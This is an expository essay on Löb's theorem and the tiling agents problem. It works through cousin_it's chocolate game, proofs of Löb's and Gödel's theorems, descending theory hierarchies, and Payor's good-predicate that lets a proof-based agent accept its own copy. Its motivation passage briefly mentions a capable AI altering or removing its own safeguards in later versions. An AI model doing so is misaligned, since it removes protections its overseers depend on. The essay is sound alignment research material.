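# Löb's theorem and self-trust: how an agent that acts on proofs can accept copies of itself as successors

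## Agents that act on proofs, and Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about what a formal theory can prove regarding its own proofs. Martin Löb published it in 1955 in answer to a question about self-referential sentences. It holds for Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers, and for the stronger theories that contain it. Each of these theories proves "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it also proves outright. The theorem matters in the study of programs that choose or build their own replacements. If a program acts only after proving that the action is acceptable, the theorem is an obstacle to its accepting even an exact copy of itself as its successor.

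One would expect an agent to accept a copy of itself as a successor, since the copy follows the same rules and is exactly as careful. To do so, the agent has to establish that whatever the copy proves will be true, even though the copy will act on proofs that nobody has found yet. Because the copy proves things by the agent's own method, this depends on whether a theory can certify its own proofs.

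Researchers in AI safety call this the tiling agents problem. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) describes tiling as roughly the situation in which a program can prove itself safe to run. Demski argues in *Understanding Trust* that the problem matters in practice because a highly capable AI system may start with the right properties and still have reason to alter or remove its safeguards later, so its designers must secure the later versions too. Demski also reports that the earlier approach ran into Löb's theorem. According to Demski, Stuart Armstrong had pointed out that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but did not show that such agents approve their successors.

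### The chocolate game

cousin_it's forum post *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) gives a very small model of the problem. A program X is either offered chocolate or shown the source code of another program Y and asked whether it accepts Y as its successor. X should say yes to chocolate, and so should every program that X accepts, every program that those programs accept, and so on without end.

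To make "and so on" precise, we define a chain as a finite sequence of programs in which each program accepts the next. Safeₙ(X) means that in every chain of at most n programs starting with X, every program says yes to chocolate. Safe₁(X) therefore covers only X itself, and Safe₂(X) also covers the programs that X accepts. X is directly safe if Safeₙ(X) holds for every n (cousin_it calls such a program a "winner"). The definition uses finite chains because, as Payor explains, it would be circular to define a safe program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only safe programs. The refuser is a program that says no to chocolate, and accepting it is the most obvious mistake in the game.

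The game leaves out nearly everything that makes agency hard. X has no environment to model and no competing goals to weigh. In cousin_it's version, X can also consult an oracle that reports whether Peano arithmetic proves a given sentence, so limited search time never forces X to guess whether a proof exists. Any remaining difficulty must come from one program having to judge another program's judgement.

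cousin_it lists three simple programs that are directly safe. All of them say yes to chocolate, and they differ in the successors they take:

1. The first accepts nobody.
2. The second accepts Y if Y has the same source code as itself.
3. The third accepts Y if Peano arithmetic proves that Y is directly safe.

The first is safe but useless as a parent. The second accepts its copy by comparing the two texts, so a copy with one variable renamed would fail the comparison. The third chooses for the right sort of reason, since it would accept any program it can prove safe, but it rejects its own copy. cousin_it attributes this to "Goedelian reasons", which Löb's theorem makes precise.

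### Proof as a statement of arithmetic

The programs look for proofs in a theory T, which is either Peano arithmetic (PA) or an extension of PA whose axioms a computer can list. PA has axioms for zero, for the step from each number to the next, and for addition and multiplication. It also has the principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Unless otherwise stated, T is sound, meaning everything it proves is true. A proof in T is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. A machine can check whether a given sequence is a proof.

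T is about numbers, so Kurt Gödel coded proofs as numbers to express statements about them in T. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains how one assigns a number to every symbol of the language and then uses elementary number theory to code a sequence of numbers as a single number. Every formula φ thereby gets a code, ⌜φ⌝, and so does every proof. "The number p codes a proof of the formula with code x" is then a relation between two numbers, and T can prove or disprove it for any particular pair by calculation. The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is a number p that codes a proof of φ in T".

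□φ and φ are different statements. If φ is "7 × 8 = 56", then φ is about a product, while □φ is about the existence of some enormous number with a complicated property. T proves things about both, and the whole subject is when T can infer one from the other.

Programs and their runs also have codes, so "X accepts Y" becomes the statement that some number codes a run of X on the input Y that halts with the answer yes. When X has no oracle and is an ordinary program that goes through possible proofs one by one, it accepts Y if its search succeeds. If the search goes on forever, X has not accepted Y, just as if it had answered no. Payor restates the game with logical sentences in place of programs and expects everything to carry over to programs that search for proofs, which this definition of "accept" makes possible.

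If X accepts Y, then T proves that X accepts Y, and most later derivations depend on this fact. The run that ended in yes has a code number, which T can check step by step, so T proves that such a number exists. Even a theory much weaker than PA proves every true statement of this purely existential kind. T can also carry out this argument in general form, so T proves the implication "if X accepts Y, then □(X accepts Y)". But if X searches forever, no finite calculation shows it, and T may have no proof that X never accepts.

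The box obeys three rules, known as the derivability conditions, which Löb isolated in his 1955 paper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* states them for PA, and in terms of T they read:

- **D1.** If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2.** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 restates the point about successful searches, that T can check any proof that exists. D2 holds because a proof of "φ implies ψ" followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ once ψ is added as the last line. D3 is D1 stated and proved inside T. T does not in general prove φ → □φ, although D1 is easy to misread as that implication. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, some true sentences have no proof in T. For such a sentence φ, the implication φ → □φ is false, so a sound theory does not prove it.

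### The diagonal lemma

Löb's proof needs a sentence that refers, in effect, to itself, and the diagonal lemma provides one. Take any formula C(x) with one free variable. The lemma supplies a sentence D for which T proves

D ↔ C(⌜D⌝).

The construction uses substitution, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives it in full. Given a number n and the code c of a formula with one free variable, a machine can compute the code of the sentence that results from writing n in place of the variable. Call this code sub(c, n). Let B(x) be the formula "C holds of sub(x, x)", let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). Then D is "C holds of sub(k, k)". Since k is the code of B(x), sub(k, k) is the code of the sentence that results from writing k in place of x in B(x). That sentence is B(k), which is D, so sub(k, k) is ⌜D⌝. T proves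 this equation, and therefore proves that D is equivalent to "C holds of ⌜D⌝".

People often read D as "I have property C". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against relying on this reading, because the lemma shows only that D and C(⌜D⌝) are provably equivalent. They have the same truth value but need not have the same meaning. The proofs below need only the equivalence.

Safety is a property that programs have or lack, so a self-referential definition of it calls for a formula with a free variable where the basic lemma has a sentence. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Solomon Feferman published a lemma of this more general kind in 1960, and Richard Montague did so in 1962. Start from a formula C(x, y) with two free variables. There is then a formula D(y) for which T proves, for all y,

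D(y) ↔ C(⌜D⌝, y),

where ⌜D⌝ is the code of the formula D(y) with its variable still in place. The construction is the one above, with y carried along untouched. Because C can itself make use of substitution, the right-hand side may contain clauses such as "T proves D of this particular program Z". That is all the machinery that the good-predicate, a notion of safety that mentions its own provability, will require.

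### Löb's theorem and its proof

Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, which is true and has no proof. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, meaning that T proves H ↔ □H. The equivalence alone allows H to be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb showed that H always has a proof. He credited the general theorem that now bears his name to the anonymous referee of his paper, who was Henkin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

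**Löb's theorem.** If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

Henkin's question is then settled at once, because T proves □H → H by the choice of H.

To prove the theorem, we assume that T proves □φ → φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x has a proof, then φ" gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). Every line in the middle column is a theorem of T.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
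|---|---|---|
| 1 | L → (□L → φ) | choice of L, left to right |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1 on line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2 on line 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | D2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □φ | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → φ | line 7 and the supposition |
| 9 | L | line 8 and the choice of L, right to left |
| 10 | □L | D1 on line 9 |
| 11 | φ | lines 8 and 10 |

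The first seven lines hold for any φ, so T can always show that a proof of L would yield a proof of φ. The argument uses the supposition only at line 8, to get from "φ has a proof" to φ. The remaining lines use the self-reference in L to derive φ.

A tempting misreading of Löb's theorem, which Yudkowsky set as a puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (2008), fails at line 10. By the deduction theorem of classical logic, if adding A as an assumption makes B provable, then A → B is provable without it. Applying this carelessly to Löb's theorem gives (□φ → φ) → φ for every φ, which implies ¬□φ → φ by propositional logic. Every unprovable statement would then be true, including 2 = 1.

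The error comes from treating □φ → φ as only an assumption. Lines 8 and 9 still hold, so L follows from T together with the assumption. But D1 at line 10 requires a proof of L in T alone, which we don't have. A commenter under the post located the error at this step. T does prove the version of Löb's theorem with □ applied to both the hypothesis and the conclusion: □(□φ → φ) → □φ. nLab's *Löb's theorem* presents that formula as an axiom for a modal operator □ that means "is provable".

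The proof uses only the three conditions on □ and the diagonal lemma, so a different notion of provability can avoid Löb's theorem only by violating one of the conditions. J. Barkley Rosser's notion, from 1936, counts φ as provable if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller code. In a consistent theory this picks out the same sentences as ordinary provability, yet T proves that ⊥, a contradiction, is not provable in Rosser's sense. But T cannot prove both D2 and D3 for Rosser's box, because the argument in the table above would then apply and T would be inconsistent. A program that used Rosser's box to reason about its successor would lose either the ability to combine two proofs or the ability to check that something is a proof. It is hard to see how it could then follow its successor's reasoning.

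### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which φ is ⊥. Here □⊥ means that T proves a contradiction, and □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if T proves its own consistency, then T proves ⊥. So no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose that T does not prove φ. Then T with ¬φ as an extra axiom is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it does not prove its own consistency. Its consistency amounts to the claim that T does not prove φ, written ¬□φ. Hence T does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, and so it does not prove the contrapositive, □φ → φ. Löb's theorem can therefore be seen as Gödel's theorem applied to one statement at a time, and readers who find the sentence L opaque may prefer this proof.

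If T is consistent, it also never proves that a particular sentence has no proof in T, even a false sentence such as "7 × 8 = 54". Everything follows from a contradiction, so by D1 and D2, T proves □⊥ → □φ for every φ, and therefore ¬□φ → ¬□⊥. A proof of ¬□φ in T would give T a proof of its own consistency, which a consistent T cannot have.

The failure is narrow. For each number n, T can check whether n codes a proof of ⊥, and if T is consistent, it proves that n does not. But T does not prove the single statement that no number codes a proof of ⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the same example to show that "for every x, T proves A(x)" is weaker than "T proves that A(x) holds for every x". A program that works in T is in a similar position towards its copy. It can conclude φ from an actual proof of φ, but not from the information that the copy will have found some proof of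 φ.

None of this is a reason to doubt that T is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond PA. We can also add ¬□⊥ to T as an axiom, but this gives a new theory with its own box and its own consistency statement, which the new theory cannot prove.

### Soundness, and proofs of soundness

Three claims about T are easy to confuse but require very different things: that T is sound, that T proves that it is sound, and that T proves □φ → φ for one particular φ. Let T be PA. Examples from multiplication, together with Goodstein's theorem, are enough to distinguish the claims. Goodstein's theorem says that certain sequences of numbers all eventually reach zero. It is true, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA does not prove it.

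| φ | Is φ true? | Does T prove φ? | Is □φ → φ true? | Does T prove □φ → φ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 8 = 56 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Goodstein's theorem | yes | no | yes | no |
| 7 × 8 = 54 | no | no | yes | no |

The fourth column shows soundness, since □φ → φ is true for every φ. If φ is false, the implication holds because T has no proof of φ. The last column is the same as the third, which is Löb's theorem. In the first row, T proves □φ → φ because it proves φ, and an implication follows from its conclusion. The bottom row is counterintuitive, because anyone who trusts PA will agree that if PA proved 7 × 8 = 54, then 7 × 8 would be 54, and that PA proves no such thing. But PA cannot prove even that implication. It refutes the equation, so from □φ → φ it would derive ¬□φ, and with that its own consistency, which it cannot prove.

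For T to prove its own soundness, the last column would have to read yes in every row. No single sentence of T can express that soundness, because the language of arithmetic cannot define arithmetical truth (Tarski's theorem). The closest substitute is the infinite list of sentences □φ → φ, but a theory that proved the whole list would prove every φ, including contradictions. Yudkowsky summarizes this in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* by saying that a mathematical system "cannot assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent", which is correct if "assert" means "prove every instance". T can still prove the instances for sentences φ that it already proves.

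Consistency is weaker than soundness, and the difference matters for a program that acts on proofs. Adding the false axiom □⊥, "T is inconsistent", to T gives a theory that is consistent but unsound. It is consistent because if it proved a contradiction, T would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. It is unsound because it proves that T has a proof of ⊥, and therefore of every statement, including "the refuser says yes to chocolate", which T does not actually prove. A program that relied on the enlarged theory would never contradict itself, but it would conclude that safety proofs exist when they don't. We therefore assume that T is sound, which implies that it is consistent.

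The bottom row of the table for the chocolate game is for the refuser. Let φ be "the refuser says yes to chocolate". An outside observer who trusts T knows that the third of cousin_it's programs will never find a proof of φ, and so will never accept the refuser because of such a proof. But T does not prove "if T proves φ, then φ", and the program's attempt to approve its own copy fails because it needs that statement.

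## Why an agent that demands proof of safety rejects its own copy

### Grounding the definition of safety

The obvious definition of a safe program is one that says yes to chocolate and accepts only safe programs. This definition is circular, and it doesn't determine whether some programs are safe. For example, cousin_it's program says yes to chocolate and accepts only exact copies of itself, so under this definition it is safe if and only if it is safe. We could call it either safe or unsafe without contradiction.

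Every chain that starts with this program consists of copies that output yes, so Safeₙ holds for every n and the program is directly safe. More generally, direct safety is the most permissive property that fits the obvious definition. Suppose S is any property that fits this definition, and X has S. Then every program X accepts has S, as does every program those programs accept, and so on. Every program in every chain from X therefore outputs yes, so X is directly safe.

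Finite chains are enough because any bad descendant is finitely many steps from X. They also allow the definition to be stated in arithmetic, since a finite sequence of programs has a code number and an infinite one generally does not. The diagonal lemma can't replace them here, because it supplies formulas that mention themselves in quotation, for example inside a box, while the obvious definition uses "safe" outside any quotation.

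We write Safe(X) for "X is directly safe". T then proves the obvious definition as a theorem about chains, which we call the unfolding rule:

Safe(X) ↔ X says yes to chocolate, and Safe(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts.

For the left-to-right direction, X alone is a chain, and putting X in front of a chain from a program Y that X accepts gives a longer chain from X. For the right-to-left direction, a chain from X is either X alone or X followed by a chain from some program that X accepts. *Working through a small tiling result* makes the same point in a footnote.

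### The direct agent, seen from outside

The direct agent, A, is the third of cousin_it's programs, with T as its theory. It accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if and only if T proves Safe(Y). Its source code contains a proof search and the definition of Safe, but does not refer to A.

If T is sound, A is directly safe. If A accepts a program Y, then T proves Safe(Y), and Safe(Y) is true because T is sound. So A accepts only directly safe programs. Since A also says yes to chocolate, the unfolding rule gives Safe(A).

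This argument needs more than consistency. Consider the false theory from the previous section, T with the extra axiom □⊥, and a program W that accepts nobody. When someone offers W chocolate, it searches for a contradiction in T and says yes only if it finds one. T is consistent, so W searches forever and never says yes. But the false theory proves that the search succeeds, and therefore proves Safe(W), so a direct agent using this theory would accept W. The posts on the chocolate game do not discuss this example, but it follows directly from the definitions.

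### The failure, step by step

A accepts its own copy if and only if T proves Safe(A). We have just shown that Safe(A) is true, but the argument assumed that T is sound, which is not available as a premise in T. To see that no other argument works in T, suppose that T proves Safe(A), and let R be the refuser.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe(Y), for every Y that A accepts | the supposition and the unfolding rule |
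| 2 | A accepts Y ↔ □Safe(Y), for every Y | A's source code |
| 3 | □Safe(Y) → Safe(Y), for every Y | lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | □Safe(R) → Safe(R) | line 3, with R for Y |
| 5 | ¬Safe(R) | the run in which R says no |
| 6 | □⊥ → □Safe(R) | everything follows from ⊥; D1 and D2 |
| 7 | □⊥ → ⊥ | lines 4, 5 and 6 |
| 8 | ⊥ | Löb's theorem |

So if T is consistent, it does not prove Safe(A), and A rejects its copy. Payor writes the core of this argument in □ notation. A proof of Safe(A) yields □(□⊥ → ⊥), which implies □⊥ by Löb's theorem.

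The absurdity is easy to see with the refuser, but line 3 would be a problem with any other program too. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(Y) → Safe(Y) for a particular Y only if it proves Safe(Y). To prove line 3, T would therefore have to prove that every program is safe.

Three further facts follow from the same derivation, although the posts on the game do not state them.

A single step of delegation is enough to cause the failure. Safe₂(A) means only that A and the programs it accepts answer yes to chocolate. T cannot prove even that, because such a proof, with R for Y, would again give □⊥ → ⊥.

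The argument also applies to programs that are not exact copies of A. Line 3 uses only one direction of line 2, the implication from □Safe(Y) to acceptance of Y. A therefore rejects every program that T proves will accept whatever T proves safe. This includes A with its variables renamed, A with a faster proof search, and an agent that uses T with additional axioms. Each of these acts on proofs in T at least as readily as A does, and A cannot prove that doing so is safe.

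T also does not prove that A rejects its copy, because a consistent T never proves that a particular sentence is unprovable in T. T does prove that A accepts its copy if and only if T is inconsistent, because the derivation in the table can be carried out within T and everything follows from a contradiction. If we assume that T is consistent, we can conclude from outside T that A rejects its copy.

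A can still accept some successors. If a program says yes to chocolate and accepts no successors, T proves that it is safe, so A accepts it. A also accepts programs that take successors only from a short list, provided T proves each program on the list safe. A cannot accept a successor that judges successors the way A does.

### Agents that choose actions by proof

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) described this obstacle before the chocolate game was introduced, for agents that have a goal and choose their actions by proof. Such an agent takes an action only if it can prove in T that the action will achieve its goal G. Building another agent is also an action, so a parent must prove that building a child will achieve G before it does so.

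Suppose that the child follows the same rule with the same T. The parent can read the child's source code and prove:

For every action b, if the child takes b, then □(b achieves G).

What the parent needs is the statement without the box:

For every action b, if the child takes b, then b achieves G.

To get from one to the other, the parent would have to infer "b achieves G" from □(b achieves G) for every action b that the child might take. By Löb's theorem, the parent can make this inference only for actions that T already proves achieve G. This is line 3 of the table, with "b achieves G" in place of Safe(Y).

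The parent could avoid relying on proofs it had not seen by working out all of the child's actions in advance and finding its own proof for each, but only if the child were no smarter than the parent. Yudkowsky points this out in a comment under Fallenstein's *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), where he says the interesting case is a child with more memory and a faster processor. If the parent had to consider every action, sensor reading and state of the world separately, the child would have to be far smaller than the parent. Yudkowsky therefore requires the parent to reason about the child's actions only in general statements, of the form "for every action", a requirement he calls the Vingean Principle.

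In announcing the paper, Yudkowsky argues that the agent should insist on proof because a self-modifying system should not run a fresh, independent risk of catastrophe at each modification. A 1% risk at each of 100 modifications, for instance, would leave only about a 37% chance that all of them go well. Proofs from true axioms carry no such risk at each step. Yudkowsky concedes that the formal agents in the paper are very far from how a realistic AI would work, but he defends them by comparison with chess, arguing that someone who cannot describe a perfect player with unlimited computing power does not yet understand the problem well enough to build a limited one.

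*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works out the obstacle for an agent that compares actions by expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. The agent has a fallback action, such as doing nothing, and a suggester that proposes improvements. The designers do not fully trust the suggester, so it must attach a proof in T that its proposal has at least as much expected utility as the fallback. The agent checks the proof and takes the fallback action if the check fails.

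Anyone who accepts that T is sound can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. But the agent cannot use the same reasoning to justify a successor built on the same plan. To do so, T would have to prove, for every action, that if T proves the action is at least as good as the successor's fallback, then the action is in fact at least as good. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is at least as good as that fallback. Fallenstein and Soares remark that this would make the successor's fallback the worst possible policy, which the designers do not want T to prove.

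The problem arises even if the agent leaves its reasoning unchanged. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, points out that a machine considering a change to its own source code cannot affirm the soundness of the reasoning it used before the change, so leaving the proof-checking part of the program untouched does not help.

### Handing over to a weaker theory

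If the child uses a different theory T′, the parent must prove in T that the relevant theorems of T′ are true. If T refutes any statement of the relevant kind, it then also proves that T′ is consistent, so T′ cannot be T, by Gödel's second theorem. T′ cannot be an extension of T either, because any contradiction in T would carry over to the extension, so T would again prove its own consistency. The child must therefore do without part of the parent's theory, and any child it builds on the same principle must give up more.

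Fallenstein illustrates the descent with a game. The player starts with a score of one. In each round an opponent, Professor Quirrell, presents a program, and the player can take the winnings and stop, double the score, or self-destruct and lose everything. Quirrell tries to cause a self-destruction. If the player doubles, the program just presented chooses the player's move in the next round, so doubling amounts to accepting that program as a successor. Self-destruction corresponds to refusing chocolate. A program is safe if no chain of doublings from it ends in self-destruction.

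Fallenstein then defines a sequence of theories. PA(0) is Peano arithmetic, and PA(n+1) adds to PA(n) the axiom "if PA(n) proves C, then C" for every formula C. The program AI(n) searches the first theorems of PA(n), up to an enormous fixed number. It doubles if one of them is "the presented program is safe", and otherwise takes the winnings.

Suppose that AI(7) is in control and Quirrell presents AI(6). PA(7) proves from AI(6)'s source code that AI(6) doubles only on programs that PA(6) proves safe. The extra axioms of PA(7) include "if PA(6) proves that p is safe, then p is safe". So AI(6) doubles only on safe programs, and since it never self-destructs, it is safe. AI(7) finds this short proof, and the score doubles.

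Suppose that Quirrell presents AI(7) with a copy of itself. The corresponding argument needs the axiom "if PA(7) proves that p is safe, then p is safe". This is an axiom of PA(8) but not of PA(7), so the argument fails and AI(7) takes the winnings.

However, because AI(7) examines only a fixed number of theorems, PA(7) can in principle prove it safe by brute force, going through each of those theorems and checking every program that AI(7) would accept. This proof would be so long that we would not expect it to be among the theorems that AI(7) examines. If the search had no limit, the derivation in the table would apply, and PA(7) would have no proof of AI(7)'s safety of any length.

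Even if Quirrell presents the programs in the most helpful order, from AI(6) down to AI(0), AI(7) and its successors can hand over control only seven times, which multiplies the score by 128. AI(0) can still double on very simple programs, such as one that always takes the winnings, but it cannot justify doubling on another member of the family. Fallenstein and Soares describe the same descent, with set theory as the weakest system, and call the solution not particularly satisfactory.

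Starting with a stronger theory allows a longer sequence of successors, but the sequence still ends. We can combine the theories PA(0), PA(1), PA(2) and so on into a single theory, PA(ω), which proves that AI(n) is safe for each particular n. An agent that uses PA(ω) can choose a first successor that uses PA(n) for any finite n, however large, but each later successor must use a lower-numbered theory than the one before. Extending the numbering to ordinals beyond ω does not help, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

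Each handover also leaves the successor able to prove fewer theorems. PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, but it does prove each individual case, and it also proves that every case is provable in PA. If we state the extra axioms for formulas with a variable, as Fallenstein and Soares do, PA(1) proves that all the cases are true, which is Goodstein's theorem. So if an agent that works in PA(1) hands over to one that works in PA, the successor cannot prove a theorem that the original agent could, even though self-improvement is meant to make successors more capable.

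The descent can be made endless. Fallenstein and Soares cite a result that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves that certain theorems of the next are true. These theorems are statements that a computer can check one time step at a time, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". Each theory also proves the next one consistent, so none contains the theory before it. An agent can use the sequence to justify rewrites indefinitely, but only for goals of this form. Fallenstein's own proposal in the doubling game replaces the number n with an unspecified constant K, so that a single program stands for every level of the descent.

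### Accepting only identical source code

The program Q, which accepts only exact copies of itself, avoids these problems. Q can reconstruct its own source code, using the substitution trick that underlies the diagonal lemma, and compare it with a candidate's code. Every chain from Q therefore has the form Q, Q, Q and so on. T proves this by ordinary induction on the length of the chain, and it also proves that Q answers yes to chocolate. Hence T proves Safe(Q).

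This argument contains no box because Q does not act on proofs. The direct agent doesn't have to prove that Q's proofs lead to true conclusions, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The direct agent therefore accepts Q as a successor, although it rejects its own copy. Q rejects the direct agent because their source codes differ.

Under this rule Q can never change, even to correct a spelling mistake in a comment or to speed up the comparison, so the rule is useless to a system that is meant to improve itself. The same weakness is known in game theory, where Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players can cooperate by submitting programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call the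 equilibria that Tennenholtz constructed "very brittle", and prefer programs that respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave the same way.

A commenter on Fallenstein's post suggested a more generous rule, under which a program accepts another if a formal theory T proves the two equivalent. A program with this rule accepts its copy, because T trivially proves that every program is equivalent to itself. It also accepts a version with renamed variables, or a faster version, if T can prove that the answers stay the same. But it still rejects every successor that would answer any question differently, even if the new answer is better, so it could never learn to accept a safe program that it had turned down.

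Under the more generous rule, the program's decisions again depend on proofs, so the same obstacle returns. If T were inconsistent, it would prove that the refuser is equivalent to this program, and the program would accept the refuser. A proof in T that the program is safe would therefore also prove that T is consistent. So the direct agent accepts Q but rejects the program with the more generous rule.

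## A good-predicate that refers to its own provability

The direct agent rejects its own copy because T cannot get from "T proves that Y is safe" to "Y is safe". In May 2025 Payor proposed a way around this in *Working through a small tiling result*, which leaves the agent's theory alone and changes the definition of a good program. Payor counts a program as good if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is provably good, in this same sense of "good". We write G for this property and call it the good-predicate:

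G(X) ↔ X says yes to chocolate, and □G(Y) holds for every Y that X accepts.

The unfolding rule for direct safety has the same form as the rule for G, but with Safe(Y) in place of □G(Y). The G-agent, B, is the direct agent A with G in place of Safe. It says yes to chocolate, and it accepts Y if and only if T proves G(Y).

### Constructing G

G occurs on both sides of the equation above, so the equation does not yet define G. The diagonal lemma with a free variable gives a formula of arithmetic that satisfies it.

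The clause □G(Y) needs some care, because a box goes in front of a particular sentence, and "G(Y)" with Y left open is not one. The clause means that if we write the code number of the program Y into the formula G(y) in place of y, T proves the resulting sentence. The function sub from the proof of the diagonal lemma gives the code of that sentence. Let C(x, y) be the formula

"y says yes to chocolate, and for every program z that y accepts, T proves the sentence with code sub(x, z)".

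The diagonal lemma gives a formula G(y) for which T proves, for all y, G(y) ↔ C(⌜G⌝, y). This is the equation we wanted, where □G(z) abbreviates "T proves the sentence with code sub(⌜G⌝, z)".

The circularity is harmless because G occurs in its own definition only inside a quotation. Written out in full, the formula G(y) contains a number from which T can compute the code of G(y), not the letter G itself. The rest is ordinary arithmetic about programs and proofs. T either has a proof of a given sentence or doesn't, regardless of whether we have already decided that the sentence is true, so G(X) is definitely true or definitely false for every program X. Payor makes this point in a footnote and adds that G, unlike direct safety, therefore needs no chains of successors to ground it.

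The program Q, which accepts only exact copies of itself, shows the difference. Under the obvious definition of safety, Q was safe if and only if it was safe, which settled nothing. Since T proves that Q says yes to chocolate and accepts only Q, the equation for G reduces to

G(Q) ↔ □G(Q).

G(Q) is therefore equivalent to its own provability, like the sentence Henkin asked about in 1952. T proves G(Q) by Löb's theorem, so Q is good and B accepts it.

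Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* describes a general theorem about this kind of self-reference. If a letter p occurs in a modal sentence φ(p) only inside boxes, there is an explicit sentence without p that solves p ↔ φ(p). The theorem covers sentences built from letters, boxes and connectives, but G also has a quantifier over programs, so we rely on the diagonal lemma instead.

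### The G-agent accepts its copy

B accepts its copy if T proves G(B). The proof is very short.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B says yes to chocolate | B's run on that question |
| 2 | B accepts Y ↔ □G(Y), for every Y | B's source code |
| 3 | G(B) ↔ (□G(Y) → □G(Y), for every Y) | the equation for G, with lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | G(B) | every statement implies itself |

B's search finds this proof, and B accepts its copy.

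The table does not use Löb's theorem, D1, D2, D3 or any assumption that T is sound. At the corresponding point, the direct agent needed □Safe(Y) → Safe(Y), which T proves only for programs it already proves safe. B needs □G(Y) → □G(Y), which is a tautology. The definition of G requires a good program's successors to come with proofs, but it does not require the proved statements to be true, so T does not have to prove that they are.

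We can check this with the refuser R, which made the direct agent fail. For the direct agent, substituting R for Y gave □Safe(R) → Safe(R), and T's own consistency followed. Here the same substitution gives □G(R) → □G(R). T still proves ¬G(R), because R refuses chocolate, but the table gives no way to derive G(R) from □G(R), so T's consistency doesn't follow.

The proof also still works if B examines only the first N theorems of T, for some large fixed N. If B accepts Y, then G(Y) is one of those theorems, so □G(Y) still follows from acceptance. The argument needs only this direction of line 2. The proof stays short however large N is, so B finds it without simulating its own search. By contrast, proving Fallenstein's AI(7) safe in its own theory requires a brute-force check of everything it might accept.

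The table includes no assumptions about T, so the argument would also work in an inconsistent theory, where B would accept every program, including its copy. Self-acceptance alone is therefore not evidence that B is careful.

### Provably safe programs are provably good

A definition that makes self-acceptance trivial might do so because it has nothing to do with safety. One test is whether B accepts every program that the direct agent accepts. Payor says it does and sketches a proof in a footnote. The sketch omits a step, which we supply here.

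Let K be the statement "for every program X, if □Safe(X), then □G(X)". We first show that T proves

(Safe(X) and □Safe(X) and K) → G(X), for every X.

To see this, we argue inside T and suppose that Safe(X), □Safe(X) and K all hold.

1. By the unfolding rule, X says yes to chocolate.
2. Let Y be any program that X accepts. The run in which X accepts Y has halted, so T can check it: □(X accepts Y).
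3. From □Safe(X) and the unfolding rule we get □(X accepts Y → Safe(Y)).
4. Combining the proofs in steps 2 and 3 by D2 gives □Safe(Y).
5. By K, □G(Y).

So X says yes to chocolate and every program it accepts is provably good, which is G(X). The rest is a calculation with boxes.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Safe(X) and □Safe(X) and K) → G(X) | the argument above |
| 2 | (□Safe(X) and □□Safe(X) and □K) → □G(X) | D1 and D2 on line 1 |
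| 3 | □Safe(X) → □□Safe(X) | D3 |
| 4 | □K → (□Safe(X) → □G(X)) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □K → K | line 4, which holds for every X |
| 6 | K | Löb's theorem |

Suppose that T proves Safe(X) for some program X. Then T also proves □Safe(X) by D1, and it proves K by line 6, so it proves G(X) by line 1. Thus, if T proves that a program is directly safe, it also proves that the program is good. Therefore B accepts every program that A accepts.

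Löb's theorem is the obstacle for the direct agent, but here it helps with the proof. To show that X is good, we need its successors to be provably good, which depends on their own successors, in chains that may never end. Ordinary induction doesn't work on an endless chain because there is no last program to start from. Löb's theorem lets us assume that the claim is provable while we are proving it, and that assumption covers the successors. Payor calls this "bizarro induction over infinite meta levels", with a question mark.

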